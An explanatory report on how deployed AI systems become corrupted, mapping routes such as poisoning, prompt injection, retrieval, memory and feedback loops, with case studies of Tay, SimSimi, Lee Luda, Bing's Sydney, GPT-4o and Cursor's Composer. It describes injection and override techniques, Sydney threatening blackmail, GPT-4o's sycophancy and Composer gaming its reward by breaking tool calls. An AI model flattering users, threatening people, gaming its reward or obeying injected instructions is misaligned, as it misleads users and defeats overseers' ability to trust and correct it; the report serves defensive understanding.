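# How Deployed AI Systems Become Corrupted, and Which Safeguards Fit Each Route

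## What counts as corruption, and where can it enter a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system, such as a chatbot, search assistant or coding agent, is an AI model together with the instructions, stored data and software that a company puts around it so that people can use it. Corruption is a change in the system's behaviour, away from what its developer or operator intended, caused by an identifiable influence. The developer is the company that trained the model, and the operator is the company that runs the product. They may be the same company.

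A corrupted chatbot might insult its users, state a planted falsehood as fact or send private files to a stranger. Each of these symptoms can have more than one cause. The same false statement can come from text the developer trained the model on two years ago, or from a web page the system looked up a second before it answered. Deleting the web page would not correct a falsehood the model learned in training.

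### The parts of a deployed system

The core of the system is a large language model, a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, numbers set during training that stay fixed until someone trains the model again. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work on attacks against AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical order of training, using the model InstructGPT as an example. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of raw internet material. The developer then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of good answers. Next, people compare answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a separate model that scores answers as those people would, which provides the reward signal. In the last stage, reinforcement learning,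 the developer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Before the finished model answers a user's question, software assembles a context, which is all the text the model will read. The context usually begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which might tell the model that it is a financial assistant and should be brief. The software also includes the conversation, and it may add memory, which consists of notes the assistant saved in earlier conversations. It may also search a document collection or the web and paste in passages that match the question, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. In the product that *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes, one component picks what goes into the context and another trims it to the permitted length. After each turn, the software stores the result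 and passes anything worth learning to memory. An agent, which is a system that can use tools such as a browser or a command line, repeats this loop many times for one request, and the output of each tool goes back into the context.

Many systems also have an output filter, which checks the model's answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. The filter is often a language model too, with its own weights and instructions. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool it and that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

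Vassilev and colleagues point out that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The operator's rules, a saved note and a stranger's web page arrive as one run of text, which matters for almost everything that can go wrong with the context. Developers can label the pieces and train the model to give some of them more authority than others, but the labels are also part of that text.

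*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also includes the human operators, whom engineers' diagrams tend to omit. Including them is sensible because someone writes the system prompt and someone has permission to change it.

### What corruption is not

A language model may invent a reference or get a sum wrong because its training left it unreliable at that task. This does not count as corruption, because the fault was present at release and nothing has changed since. The incident guide of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, gives the example of an agent that closes the curtain when its user says "thanks". This is an ordinary error unless something taught the agent to do it. Vassilev and colleagues likewise exclude inaccuracy that stems from design flaws.

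*Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), however, treats invented facts and bias as data risks alongside poisoning, because noisy or lopsided training data can produce these faults. The paper is right about the causes, but a repair team has a particular item to find and remove when someone has planted a document, and not when good data is generally scarce.

Software faults are separate from corruption when they leave the model and everything it reads intact, as when a service goes down, responds slowly or shows one customer another customer's page. Such faults have their own literature, for example *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examines symptoms and root causes. A bug that alters the context is harder to classify. If a faulty update drops half of the system prompt, the model answers under the wrong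 instructions. This is corruption through the system prompt, even though the fix is a code change.

Misuse counts as corruption only when it causes an AI system to depart from the behaviour its developer intended. If a fraudster asks a writing assistant for a polite letter from a bank and the assistant writes it, the assistant has done what it was built to do and has not been corrupted. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists phishing text and malware among its AI incidents, which is reasonable for a security team that has to respond to them. But if the developer trained the assistant to refuse such requests and the fraudster found a wording that got round the refusal, the assistant has been corrupted, even if the effect lasts for only one conversation.

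Corruption therefore doesn't require an attacker. An operator can write a clumsy instruction, or a company can unintentionally change a model's behavior by fine-tuning it on a dataset that looks harmless. The developer and operator may also want different things. If an operator writes a system prompt instructing the model to flatter a product, the prompt may serve the operator's aims but break the developer's rules. Whether the system then counts as corrupted depends on whose intention is the standard.

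### A formula that places every route

A route is the part of the system through which the corrupting influence enters. One line of notation is enough to keep the routes apart:

y ~ p_θ(y | s, m, r, x)

The answer y is a random draw from a probability distribution p. The weights θ and the four pieces of context together determine that distribution: the system prompt s, memory m, retrieved text r, and x, the user's words in the conversation so far. The weights have a history of their own, which a second line records:

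θ = Train(D, F)

D stands for the training data, and F for the feedback, such as ratings, that the developer turns into a reward signal.

This is a trimmed version of a standard model. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) writes the probability of an answer Y as P_θ(Y | C), where C is the whole context. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the survey expands this probability into a product of each token's probability given the context and the tokens already written. It divides C into six components: instructions, retrieved knowledge, tool descriptions, memory, the current state of the user or the world, and the user's request. The trimmed version has only four letters. Tool descriptions go with s, because the operator installs the tools, and tool results and other freshly fetched facts go with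 r.

Each route now has an address:

- Online learning means that the developer keeps updating a deployed system from its users' messages, ratings or behaviour. It acts through F. In symbols, θ at time t+1 equals Update(θ at time t, F at time t), so what users do today shapes the answers that everyone gets tomorrow.
- A hostile prompt acts through x and leaves θ alone.
- Third-party fine-tuning starts from finished weights and trains them further on somebody else's data: θ′ = Train(θ, D′). The original θ still exists, and the developer may be running it elsewhere without any trouble.
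- Data poisoning acts through D. Somebody plants material in the training data, and the developer trains on it unawares.
- Retrieval contamination acts through r. Somebody plants false claims in documents that the system looks up when it answers.
- Corrupted memory acts through m.
- The operator's own instructions act through s.

A list of the ways an AI system can become corrupted should include memory and the system prompt, because both appear in the formula and a change in either can alter the answer, just as a change in x can. People who make such lists often stop after retrieval.

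The formula also separates the routes into two families. Influences on D, F or θ change the function itself, so they can show up in any conversation, although a backdoor (trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input) may not show up for months. Influences on s, m, r or x change only the function's input, so removing the bad text restores the old behaviour without any change to the weights.

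Changing the context alone can change an AI system's behaviour a great deal, and this is easy to check by experiment. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) tested the same model with three contexts of increasing quality: a vague one, a structured one with clear roles and typed tools, and a hardened one that also separated trusted from untrusted text and asked for confirmation before making changes. The agent was better at resisting inventing facts when the context scored higher for factual grounding, and better at resisting manipulation when it scored higher for guardrails. The direction of the effect matches the formula's prediction, but its size needs an independent check because Bousetouane works for the company behind the testing tool that did the scoring.

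Because y is a random draw, a single bad answer is weak evidence of corruption. A healthy system produces unwanted answers at some rate, and corruption raises that rate. The same input may also fail to reproduce the bad answer, so CoSAI tells operators to keep the raw outputs together with the prompts and settings that produced them.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Who must act | How long the effect lasts | How many users it reaches | What undoes it |
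|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning (F) | Users who send enough messages or ratings to shift the updates | Until the developer reverses the updates | Everyone whom the updated model serves | Return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) |
| Hostile prompt (x) | One user | The conversation | That user | A new conversation |
| Third-party fine-tuning (θ) | Anyone with the weights or access to a fine-tuning service | As long as the altered copy is in use | Users of that copy | Return to the original weights |
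| Data poisoning (D) | Someone who can place material where the developer collects data | Until the developer replaces the weights | Potentially everyone; with a backdoor, only inputs that contain the trigger | Retraining without the planted material, or a checkpoint from before it |
| Retrieved text (r) | Someone who can publish or edit a page that the system looks up | As long as the system can find the page | Everyone whose question brings up the page | Removing or blocking the page |
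| Memory (m) | The user, or an outsider whose text the assistant saves | Until someone deletes the entry | Usually one account; more if accounts share a memory | Deleting the entry |
| Operator instructions (s) | The operator's staff, or an intruder with their access | Until the operator corrects the prompt | Every user of the product | Restoring the earlier prompt |

The last column concerns the system, not the harm it has caused. Starting a new conversation clears a hostile prompt but does not recall an email that an agent has already sent. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. The table lists the reach of a hostile prompt as one user, but that reach grows once the system can act on other people's data.

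Corruption in the system prompt s is easier to reverse than corruption in the training data D, although either can affect every user. An operator can restore the previous system prompt as soon as someone notices the problem, but a developer with poisoned training data must first find the planted material, or at least work out which checkpoint came before it.

### Where one route ends and another begins

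Some of these routes look alike up close, and the literature does not agree on names. A few rules settle most cases.

Third-party fine-tuning is defined by who ran the training, and poisoning by who planted the data. If a company trains another firm's model further on the company's own records, that is third-party fine-tuning, whatever the effect or intent. If an outsider slips doctored examples into a dataset and the developer trains on them, that is poisoning, at any stage of training. A case can be both, as when a third party fine-tunes a model on a dataset that somebody else has doctored. Repair then requires restoring the old weights and fixing the dataset, because retraining on the same data would corrupt the model again.

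Online learning is also close to poisoning. It takes in material from ordinary use of a running product, through an update process that the developer built for the purpose, whereas in poisoning someone plants the material in data that the developer gathers for training. Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" for both.

Prompt injection and retrieval contamination both enter through r, but prompt injection inserts an instruction, while retrieval contamination inserts a claim. Suppose a shopping assistant looks up a page about child seats. It is prompt injection if the page contains hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and recommend one brand. It is retrieval contamination if the page contains a false claim that independent tests found that brand the safest. A defence against one can miss the other completely. For example, a model that never obeyed commands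 from web pages could still recommend the brand because of the false claim.

Published taxonomies blur this distinction and disagree about whether the same doctored document counts as injection or poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues classify the poisoning of a document collection as indirect prompt injection, their term for injection through outside material. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) puts retrieval memory in a single poisoning category with training data, fine-tuning data and the weights themselves. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that the word "poisoning" is too coarse by itself because an attacker can poison a pre-training corpus, a document store, a tool description or a memory. They say the same of "prompt injection", since the hostile text may come from the user, a retrieved page, a stored memory or a tool.

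Sources also differ over what to call an attack that the user types. Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompt injection" when the attacker is the system's main user. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang separate jailbreaking, which gets a model to break its safety rules, from prompt injection, which gets it to treat an attacker's text as instructions. For repair, the useful distinction is between a hostile prompt, which the user enters directly, and an injection, which is hidden in material the system reads for the user, who is often the victim.

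Finally, an influence can spread from one part of a system to another. An assistant may read a planted page (r) and save a line from it (m), and that line remains after the page is gone. A developer may also collect users' conversations (x) as training data for the next model (D), a possibility that CoSAI wants operators to track. In such cases, every part that still holds a copy needs cleaning, so identifying where the text first entered is not enough.

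### Why sort by point of entry

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system (predictive or generative), the stage of the life cycle (training or deployment), and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. They list four goals for attacks on generative systems: making the system unavailable to others, violating its integrity so that it produces what the attacker wants, extracting private information, and enabling misuse by getting round restrictions. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker can do little more than send queries.

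The part about access matches the formula most closely. It lists four capabilities that correspond to the formula's letters: control of training data (D), query access (x), control of outside resources that the system reads (r), and control of the model (θ). It has no separate headings for memory or the system prompt.

This scheme works well for planning defences against possible attackers, but it is less useful when a system is already misbehaving. Prompt injection appears under all four goals, so knowing the goal does not identify the route. Integrity violations include both poisoned training data and injected prompts, which need different repairs. The attacker's knowledge matters a great deal when designing a test but hardly at all when repairing the system. The scheme also covers only attacks, so it leaves out an operator's own bad instruction.

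*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) treats the point of entry as its own category, separate from the phase of the attack and the identity of the attacker, but allows only two values, data-based and prompt-based. A changed system prompt and a hostile user message therefore both count as prompt-based, even though the system prompt reaches every customer rather than just one.

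Repair guides are more specific. CoSAI says to "apply remediations specific to the compromised level". For an assistant with memory, that means resetting the memory and isolating sessions. For a system that retrieves documents, it means quarantining suspect sources. Other repairs include removing poisoned data from the dataset, rolling a compromised model back to a secure version, and rewriting a bad system prompt. CoSAI also says to copy the evidence first, including the weights and the state of the document database, because a hasty reset can destroy the only trace of what happened.

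Where corruption enters a system also affects who can respond to it. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a company that deploys or operates an AI system may need to disable an application or cut off a compromised integration, while the model's provider may need to retrain it, freeze a fine-tuning pipeline or roll back to a safe checkpoint. An operator that rents its model from another firm can correct s within hours but has no way to correct D.

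Classifying corruption by entry point is harder at the start of an incident, when investigators may not know the entry point. Bousetouane observes that a failed test can show that an agent ignored a policy without showing whether the cause was conflicting instructions, poor source material or a missing guardrail. The classification lists possible causes, but investigators still have to find the one that applies. The remedy depends on that diagnosis, as with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 after less than a day. Vassilev and colleagues record Tay as a case of poisoning through online learning, which would call for restoring earlier weights. A bot that merely repeated what users typed would instead need a block on repeating.

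## Did Tay learn its abuse from users, and what happened to other early chatbots?

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. It imitated a 19-year-old American and was aimed at people aged 18 to 24. By the end of the day it had posted praise of Hitler and a call for genocide, and Microsoft switched it off. Many of the worst posts, and probably most, came from a command that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed. The usual explanation, also given in NIST's taxonomy, is that Tay learned from racist messages sent by hostile users, which may be partly true.

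### Tay's single day

Tay first posted at 8:14 a.m., according to *Tay AI*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture. That day the technology news site TNW (2016) gave examples of what Tay could do on command, including telling jokes, playing games, commenting on photos and reading horoscopes, but repeating text was not among them.

At about 2 pm Eastern time, someone posted about Tay on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan whose regulars enjoy provoking people. The thread drew 315 replies. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, read the threads soon afterwards and reconstructed the day on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Thomas found that the 4chan users baited Tay more or less at random for several hours, with no idea how it worked. At about 4:50 pm, a Twitter user discovered the phrase "repeat after me"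 by chance. Five minutes later, another user posted instructions and a demonstration on 4chan.

Thomas's times are probably Pacific, because he puts the first 4chan thread at 11:00, so the command became known at nearly 8 p.m. on the east coast. Microsoft shut Tay down at about midnight, some 16 hours and roughly 96,000 posts after launch. The command had been public for only the last four hours.

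Microsoft explained the failure in more than one way. In an emailed statement printed in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), the company called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another early statement, reported in NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), it accused users of abusing Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, the vice president in charge of Microsoft's research division, wrote in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) that a "coordinated attack" had exploited a "vulnerability". He admitted a critical oversight but did not say what the vulnerability was.

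Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, doubted that users had coordinated, since people don't need a plan to send rude messages to a bot. The 4chan threads suggest limited coordination, in which people who had been acting on their own shared a working method once one of them had found it.

### The evidence for repetition

BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to get an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. The same user then tried the "repeat after me" command, and it worked. According to the article, many of the most glaring posts followed the same pattern.

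Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, made the broadest check. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), Ottenheimer reports analysing tens of thousands of Tay's posts and finding that the cause of the objectionable ones was "almost always dictation". Attackers would then screenshot only the last step, so that Tay seemed to have come up with the remark itself. Ottenheimer gives no count, and describes the published sample of conversations as non-random. The post also cites The Verge as having reached the same conclusion. The Verge searched Tay's posts and traced many of the nastiest to copying, but the next sentence of its article, which Thomas quotes and Ottenheimer leaves out, says that some of the weirder posts came unprompted.

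The timing also supports repetition over learning. 4chan's users had been sending Tay abuse for almost six hours before anyone publicised the command, and Thomas saw no sign that the abuse had changed Tay's behaviour in the first few hours. If Tay had been learning quickly from the messages it received, the change should have begun that afternoon. However, Thomas relied on forum threads and screenshots rather than Tay's full record.

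Thomas's original blog post said that the command taught Tay by adding the dictated text to its language system, where Tay could reuse and remix it in later conversations. Within hours, Thomas withdrew this claim in an update. A search had found no evidence that Tay used the text again, and it now appeared that Tay had only repeated it on the spot.

If that is right, most of Tay's abusive posts were responses to hostile prompts, which normally affect only the user who types them. Tay's answers reached far more people because Tay posted them on a public account and users shared screenshots of them.

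Nobody outside Microsoft knows why the command existed. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas suggested it was a leftover rule from ALICE, an old open-source chatbot that works from hand-written rules. Ottenheimer calls this "scientific proof", which is too strong. The version of ALICE that Thomas tried did echo whatever followed "repeat this", but it answered "repeat after me" with three dots. Tay may have used a different set of rules, or Microsoft itself may have written the command as a game.

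Another built-in function produced some other offensive posts. Tay could circle a face in a photo and add a caption, and users sent it pictures of Hitler. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025), which otherwise repeats the popular account that Tay learned its abuse from users, records the caption "swag alert" on a photo of a Nazi leader. A program that captions any face it receives can do this without having learned racism from users.

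### The evidence for learning

Tay's developers described it as a system that learned. "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets," the Microsoft researcher Kati London told BuzzFeed News before the release. CNN (2016) reported that Tay picked up new language as people talked to it, and that Microsoft had filtered Tay's original data but did not seem to have filtered this new language. Walker infers from London's remark that Tay drew on racist messages from some users when it answered others.

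That inference goes beyond the remark. Tay's website, quoted by Know Your Meme, made the same promise and added "so the experience can be more personalized for you". TNW likewise reported that Tay got smarter by using a person's own information, which that person could delete. Remembering each user's details is learning in a sense, but it would not carry one user's abuse into another user's conversation.

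Posts that Tay wrote without being commanded to are better evidence. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reports that when someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The article also describes two posts that expressed opposite opinions of the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner. CNN adds that users found a way to trick Tay into agreeing with hateful statements. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up.

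Dictation cannot account for these posts, but Tay did not necessarily learn them from users. Thomas thought the Gervais sentence was typical of a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text and had put Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism together in the wrong place. Microsoft had built Tay partly from public data, so the association could have been there at launch. Short replies such as "it was made up" can also be stock phrases that are abusive only as answers to certain questions. Know Your Meme explains some of Tay's offensive messages this way.

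Tay's posts on Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game world, show that something in the system changed during the day. Tay replied "i think i do" to one user who was pressing the subject, but later sent almost identical replies condemning Gamergate. The Washington Post attributed these to Tay's editorial staff, and Thomas attributed them to a rule against trolling. On either reading, people at Microsoft had written the new answers by hand, so a change in Tay's behaviour over the day does not by itself show that it was learning.

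The strongest reason to keep the question open is XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft was already running in China, which CNN said worked similarly to Tay. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that in 2018 XiaoIce drew 70% of its answers from its past conversations. If Tay had the same design, it could have saved one user's sentence and sent it to another user as a reply, without any retraining or command. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine rather than AI, which would fit this design, but nobody has confirmed the commenter's identity. Tay also had only one day to collect conversations, compared with the four years XiaoIce had had by 2018.

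Chatbots can pick up abuse from users. Thomas quotes a developer whose bot became "casually racist" a day or two after activation. The developer checked the logs and found that one vitriolic person was responsible. Months later the bot was much better but still occasionally made racist remarks.

Only Microsoft could run the same check on Tay. It would have to find an abusive phrase in an unprompted reply, then search the day's earlier messages for a different user who had supplied it. Microsoft has published neither the logs nor a description of how Tay composed its replies, so nobody outside the company can say whether Tay learned from the public that day, or how much. No press account traces a phrase from one user to a reply Tay sent to another user who had not asked for it.

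The learning account has nevertheless become the official one. In October 2020, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, released by Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a copy of the catalogue's case list, classes Tay as a case of poisoned training data and cites two sources, Lee's post and a magazine article. A later version, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, adds that attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's data and that Tay then used their language unprompted with innocent users. This is close to the claim that Thomas made and withdrew in 2016. In July 2026 INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, still listed Tay first among its prominent real-world cases of data poisoning.

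The catalogue's entry on Tay deserves some weight because Microsoft contributed to the catalogue, and its staff were in a position to know how Tay worked. But the entry adds no technical detail to what was already public, and the later lists that repeat it add no evidence.

Microsoft's response also leaves it unclear whether Tay learned its abuse from users. The company deleted the worst posts, took Tay offline and said it was working on "the specific vulnerability". That phrase fits a faulty command better than a model that had learned bad language. On 30 March Microsoft turned Tay on again by mistake during testing. Tay sent 4,200 posts in 15 minutes, many with the message that users were too fast and should take a rest, before Microsoft turned it off again. The company released a successor, Zo, that December.

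### SimSimi, which users did teach

SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot that dates from 2002, does learn what to say from its users. When it has no answer to a question, it asks the user for one. According to *Chatbots’ Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, that answer joins a main database of more than 115 million conversation pairs, which the service searches for a suitable reply when someone writes to it. In the Windows app store, the developer warned that SimSimi's words were "totally taught by users", as quoted in The City's *The digital playground bully* (2017).

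By March 2017 schoolchildren in Ireland were using this feature for bullying. A pupil could enter a classmate's name as the message and an insult as the reply. Anyone who then typed the name could receive the insult, as an interviewee explained to TheJournal.ie. The BBC's *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi* reported that pupils were getting abuse when they typed in their own names. The victims had not provoked the bot or asked it to repeat anything. The bot had passed abuse from one user to another, which the evidence on Tay does not show.

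The evidence that SimSimi learned from its users while deployed is therefore very strong. The developer advertised the feature and admitted the abuse, and anyone could have tested whether replies passed between users by teaching SimSimi a reply to an invented name and asking a friend to type that name on another phone.

SimSimi learns from users without being retrained. It stores what they teach it in a list of messages and replies, so the operator can in principle delete one bad reply without changing anything else. A developer cannot remove a single learned response from a model's weights in this way.

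The operator suspended access in the Republic of Ireland on 29 March 2017 and, according to BBC's *SimSimi*, left users the message "I do not talk in Ireland for a while". Children in Northern Ireland could still download the app, and police in County Down issued a warning about it. Webwise, an Irish internet safety service, describes a setting to switch off "bad words". Such a filter can catch swearing, but a cruel rumour about a named child may contain no bad words. Neither the suspension nor the filter would have removed the taught replies from the database. Thailand had already banned the app in 2012, after users taught it profanity and criticism of leading politicians, and the developer suspended it in Brazil in 2018 over bullying and death threats.

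SimSimi is distantly connected to Tay through XiaoIce, another Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft's engineers compared the first version of XiaoIce with SimSimi, and *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) says that SimSimi inspired how they designed and deployed XiaoIce. People at Microsoft were therefore familiar with the idea of a teaching function, though this does not show that Tay had one.

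### Lee Luda, whose words came from private messages

In December 2020, the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. About 750,000 people talked to it within three weeks. Users published screenshots of Luda's hostile remarks about lesbians, Black people and disabled people, and Scatter Lab withdrew the bot in January 2021. To outsiders, the case looked like a repeat of Tay, especially because some users had been trying to draw Luda into sexual or abusive talk.

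Luda's replies also contained what looked like real people's names and addresses. This suggested that the details had not come from Luda's users, because people trying to make a chatbot sound racist do not usually teach it strangers' addresses. They came from Science of Love, another Scatter Lab app, where people had submitted their private chats to have their relationships analyzed.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won in April 2021. It found that the company had trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. Luda chose its replies from about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. Its contemptuous remarks about minorities were therefore probably sentences that real people had once written to a partner or friend.

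The evidence that the private details came from the corpus is strong, because a regulator examined how the company had built the system. The evidence is slightly weaker for the hateful remarks, because a user's leading question helps determine which stored sentence the chatbot returns. Nobody had planted the messages, so this was not data poisoning. The fault was already present at release, so it was not corruption in the strict sense either.

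Blocking the rudest users would not have removed the private messages from the system. Scatter Lab said it would discard the database of replies and the model, and in 2022 it brought Luda back with a new model that generated its own sentences.

### Sydney, which appeared within a conversation

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, which combined the company's search engine with a chat model running on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. "Sydney" was the model's internal code name, and the public adopted it for the moody, threatening persona that appeared in some conversations. In a two-hour exchange with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot said it loved him and insisted that he did not love his spouse. It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and expose him.

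Microsoft said that long sessions could confuse the model and lead to answers in a tone the company did not intend. This is plausible, because the model's earlier answers become part of its context. The operator's instructions make up much of the context at the start of a chat, but only a small part after two hours. If the conversation has become melodramatic by then, the most likely continuation is more melodrama. Roose's conversation with Sydney did not retrain the model, so the effect did not carry over to the next user.

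Microsoft's first fix, about ten days after the launch, was to limit sessions to five turns and make the program end a chat when a user asked about the program's feelings. Sydney became much harder to bring out, as one would expect if long conversations were producing it. But Microsoft also changed the system prompt, telling the model to end conversations in which it disagreed with the user and not to discuss life, existence or sentience, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the shorter sessions. Microsoft later raised the limit in steps to 30 turns.

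Length was only part of the cause. In November 2022, months before Roose's conversation, a user of a test version had complained on a Microsoft support forum about hostile and grandiose answers from Sydney. The model's training had evidently left it able to adopt this persona, and certain conversations brought it out. There is good evidence that context mattered, because the behaviour came and went while the model stayed in service. It is harder to say how much the training was to blame, since Microsoft published little about it.

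Web search also let one conversation with Sydney influence another without any change to the weights, because users could publish a conversation and the search engine could find it. Marvin von Hagen, who had posted Bing Chat's secret instructions on Twitter, asked it a few days later what it thought of him. It searched the web, found the post and called him a potential threat to its integrity. After Microsoft imposed its limits, a website called Bring Sydney Back used hidden text to override the system prompt and bring back the persona. Users could also still reach the older model through a setting called Creative Mode, until Microsoft removed it in August 2024.

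## How can users change a system that keeps learning from them?

Many newer systems use online learning, which changes the model's weights, whereas SimSimi added to a list of replies. Online learning lets users change the answers that everyone gets, either deliberately or without knowing it.

### From a reaction to new weights

Users react to the system's answers, for example by pressing a thumbs-up button, complaining, or undoing a change the system made to their code. The company converts these reactions into a reward signal, or uses them to choose past answers as training examples. It then trains the model to give more answers like the well-received ones, releases the new version to everyone, and repeats the process with users' reactions to that version.

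*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked with Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users could put a heart on an answer, and did so about once in every 1,000 messages. The researchers collected a million answers, 100,000 of them with hearts, and trained a second model, called a reward model, to estimate how likely an answer was to get one. It can score any answer, including the vast majority that get no heart. People who give hearts, often while chatting for company or getting help with personal writing, therefore influence how the chatbot answers everyone else.

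Companies rarely train on user reactions alone. They combine several scores, and in simplified form the reward for an answer y is

R(y) = w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + w₃r₃(y)

Each r is a score, such as helpfulness, safety or predicted hearts, and each w is the weight the company gives that score. The loop can go wrong through manipulation, where somebody supplies false reactions to steer the model, or through drift, where sincere reactions reward something that neither the company nor the users wanted more of.

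### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. No one had attacked the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The votes probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

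OpenAI also noted that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. An invented example shows how such changes can favor flattery when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the votes score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the votes carry a quarter of the weight, the honest answer still wins, 0.725 to 0.6. If a second new signal gives the same scores as the votes and also takes a quarter of the weight, the primary signal is left with half, and the flattering answer wins, 0.7 to 0.65.

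OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published neither the real weights nor a comparison with a version trained without the votes, so nobody outside the company can say how much the votes contributed. Meta's experiment is better evidence that training on user approval can make a model worse, because the researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3) and gave each to a random group of users. Compared with the version with a weight of 0, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts and the 0.3 version received 28% more, while their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

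The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and it started saying goodbye too often. Users tend to give a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of answers containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the strongest version, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed something unclear. Hearts increased by 28%, but from a base of one per 1,000 messages, so the gain was only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

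Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Both generally looked good, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the A/B test over its testers and later called this the wrong decision. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test was a poor check for it because its measures of success included thumbs-up votes, which the company had just trained the model to earn.

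### How Cursor's model gamed its reward

Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI, runs a much faster loop. In 2026 it could release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens of usage data, converts programmers' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs automated tests and releases the new version if they show no significant decline. Because releases are so frequent, almost all the data comes from the version being trained. Learning from an older version's answers is harder and more likely to overshoot. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

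Twice, however, training taught Composer to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure, a problem engineers call reward hacking. The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failure.

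A simplified calculation shows why this paid. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is

p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

An attempt with an 80% chance of success is worth 0.6, which is better than breaking the call. An attempt with a 30% chance is worth −0.4, so breaking the call scores higher, even though the programmer loses a 30% chance of getting the work done. The model gains by breaking the call whenever the chance of success is below 50%. To remedy this, Cursor counted broken calls as failures. In the simplified version, a broken call is then worth −1, so any attempt with some chance of success is better.

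The model could learn to make broken calls from examples that Cursor threw away, probably because the probabilities of all its possible outputs must add up to 1. On hard tasks, training kept lowering the probability of valid attempts. Some of that probability went to broken calls, which training never made less likely.

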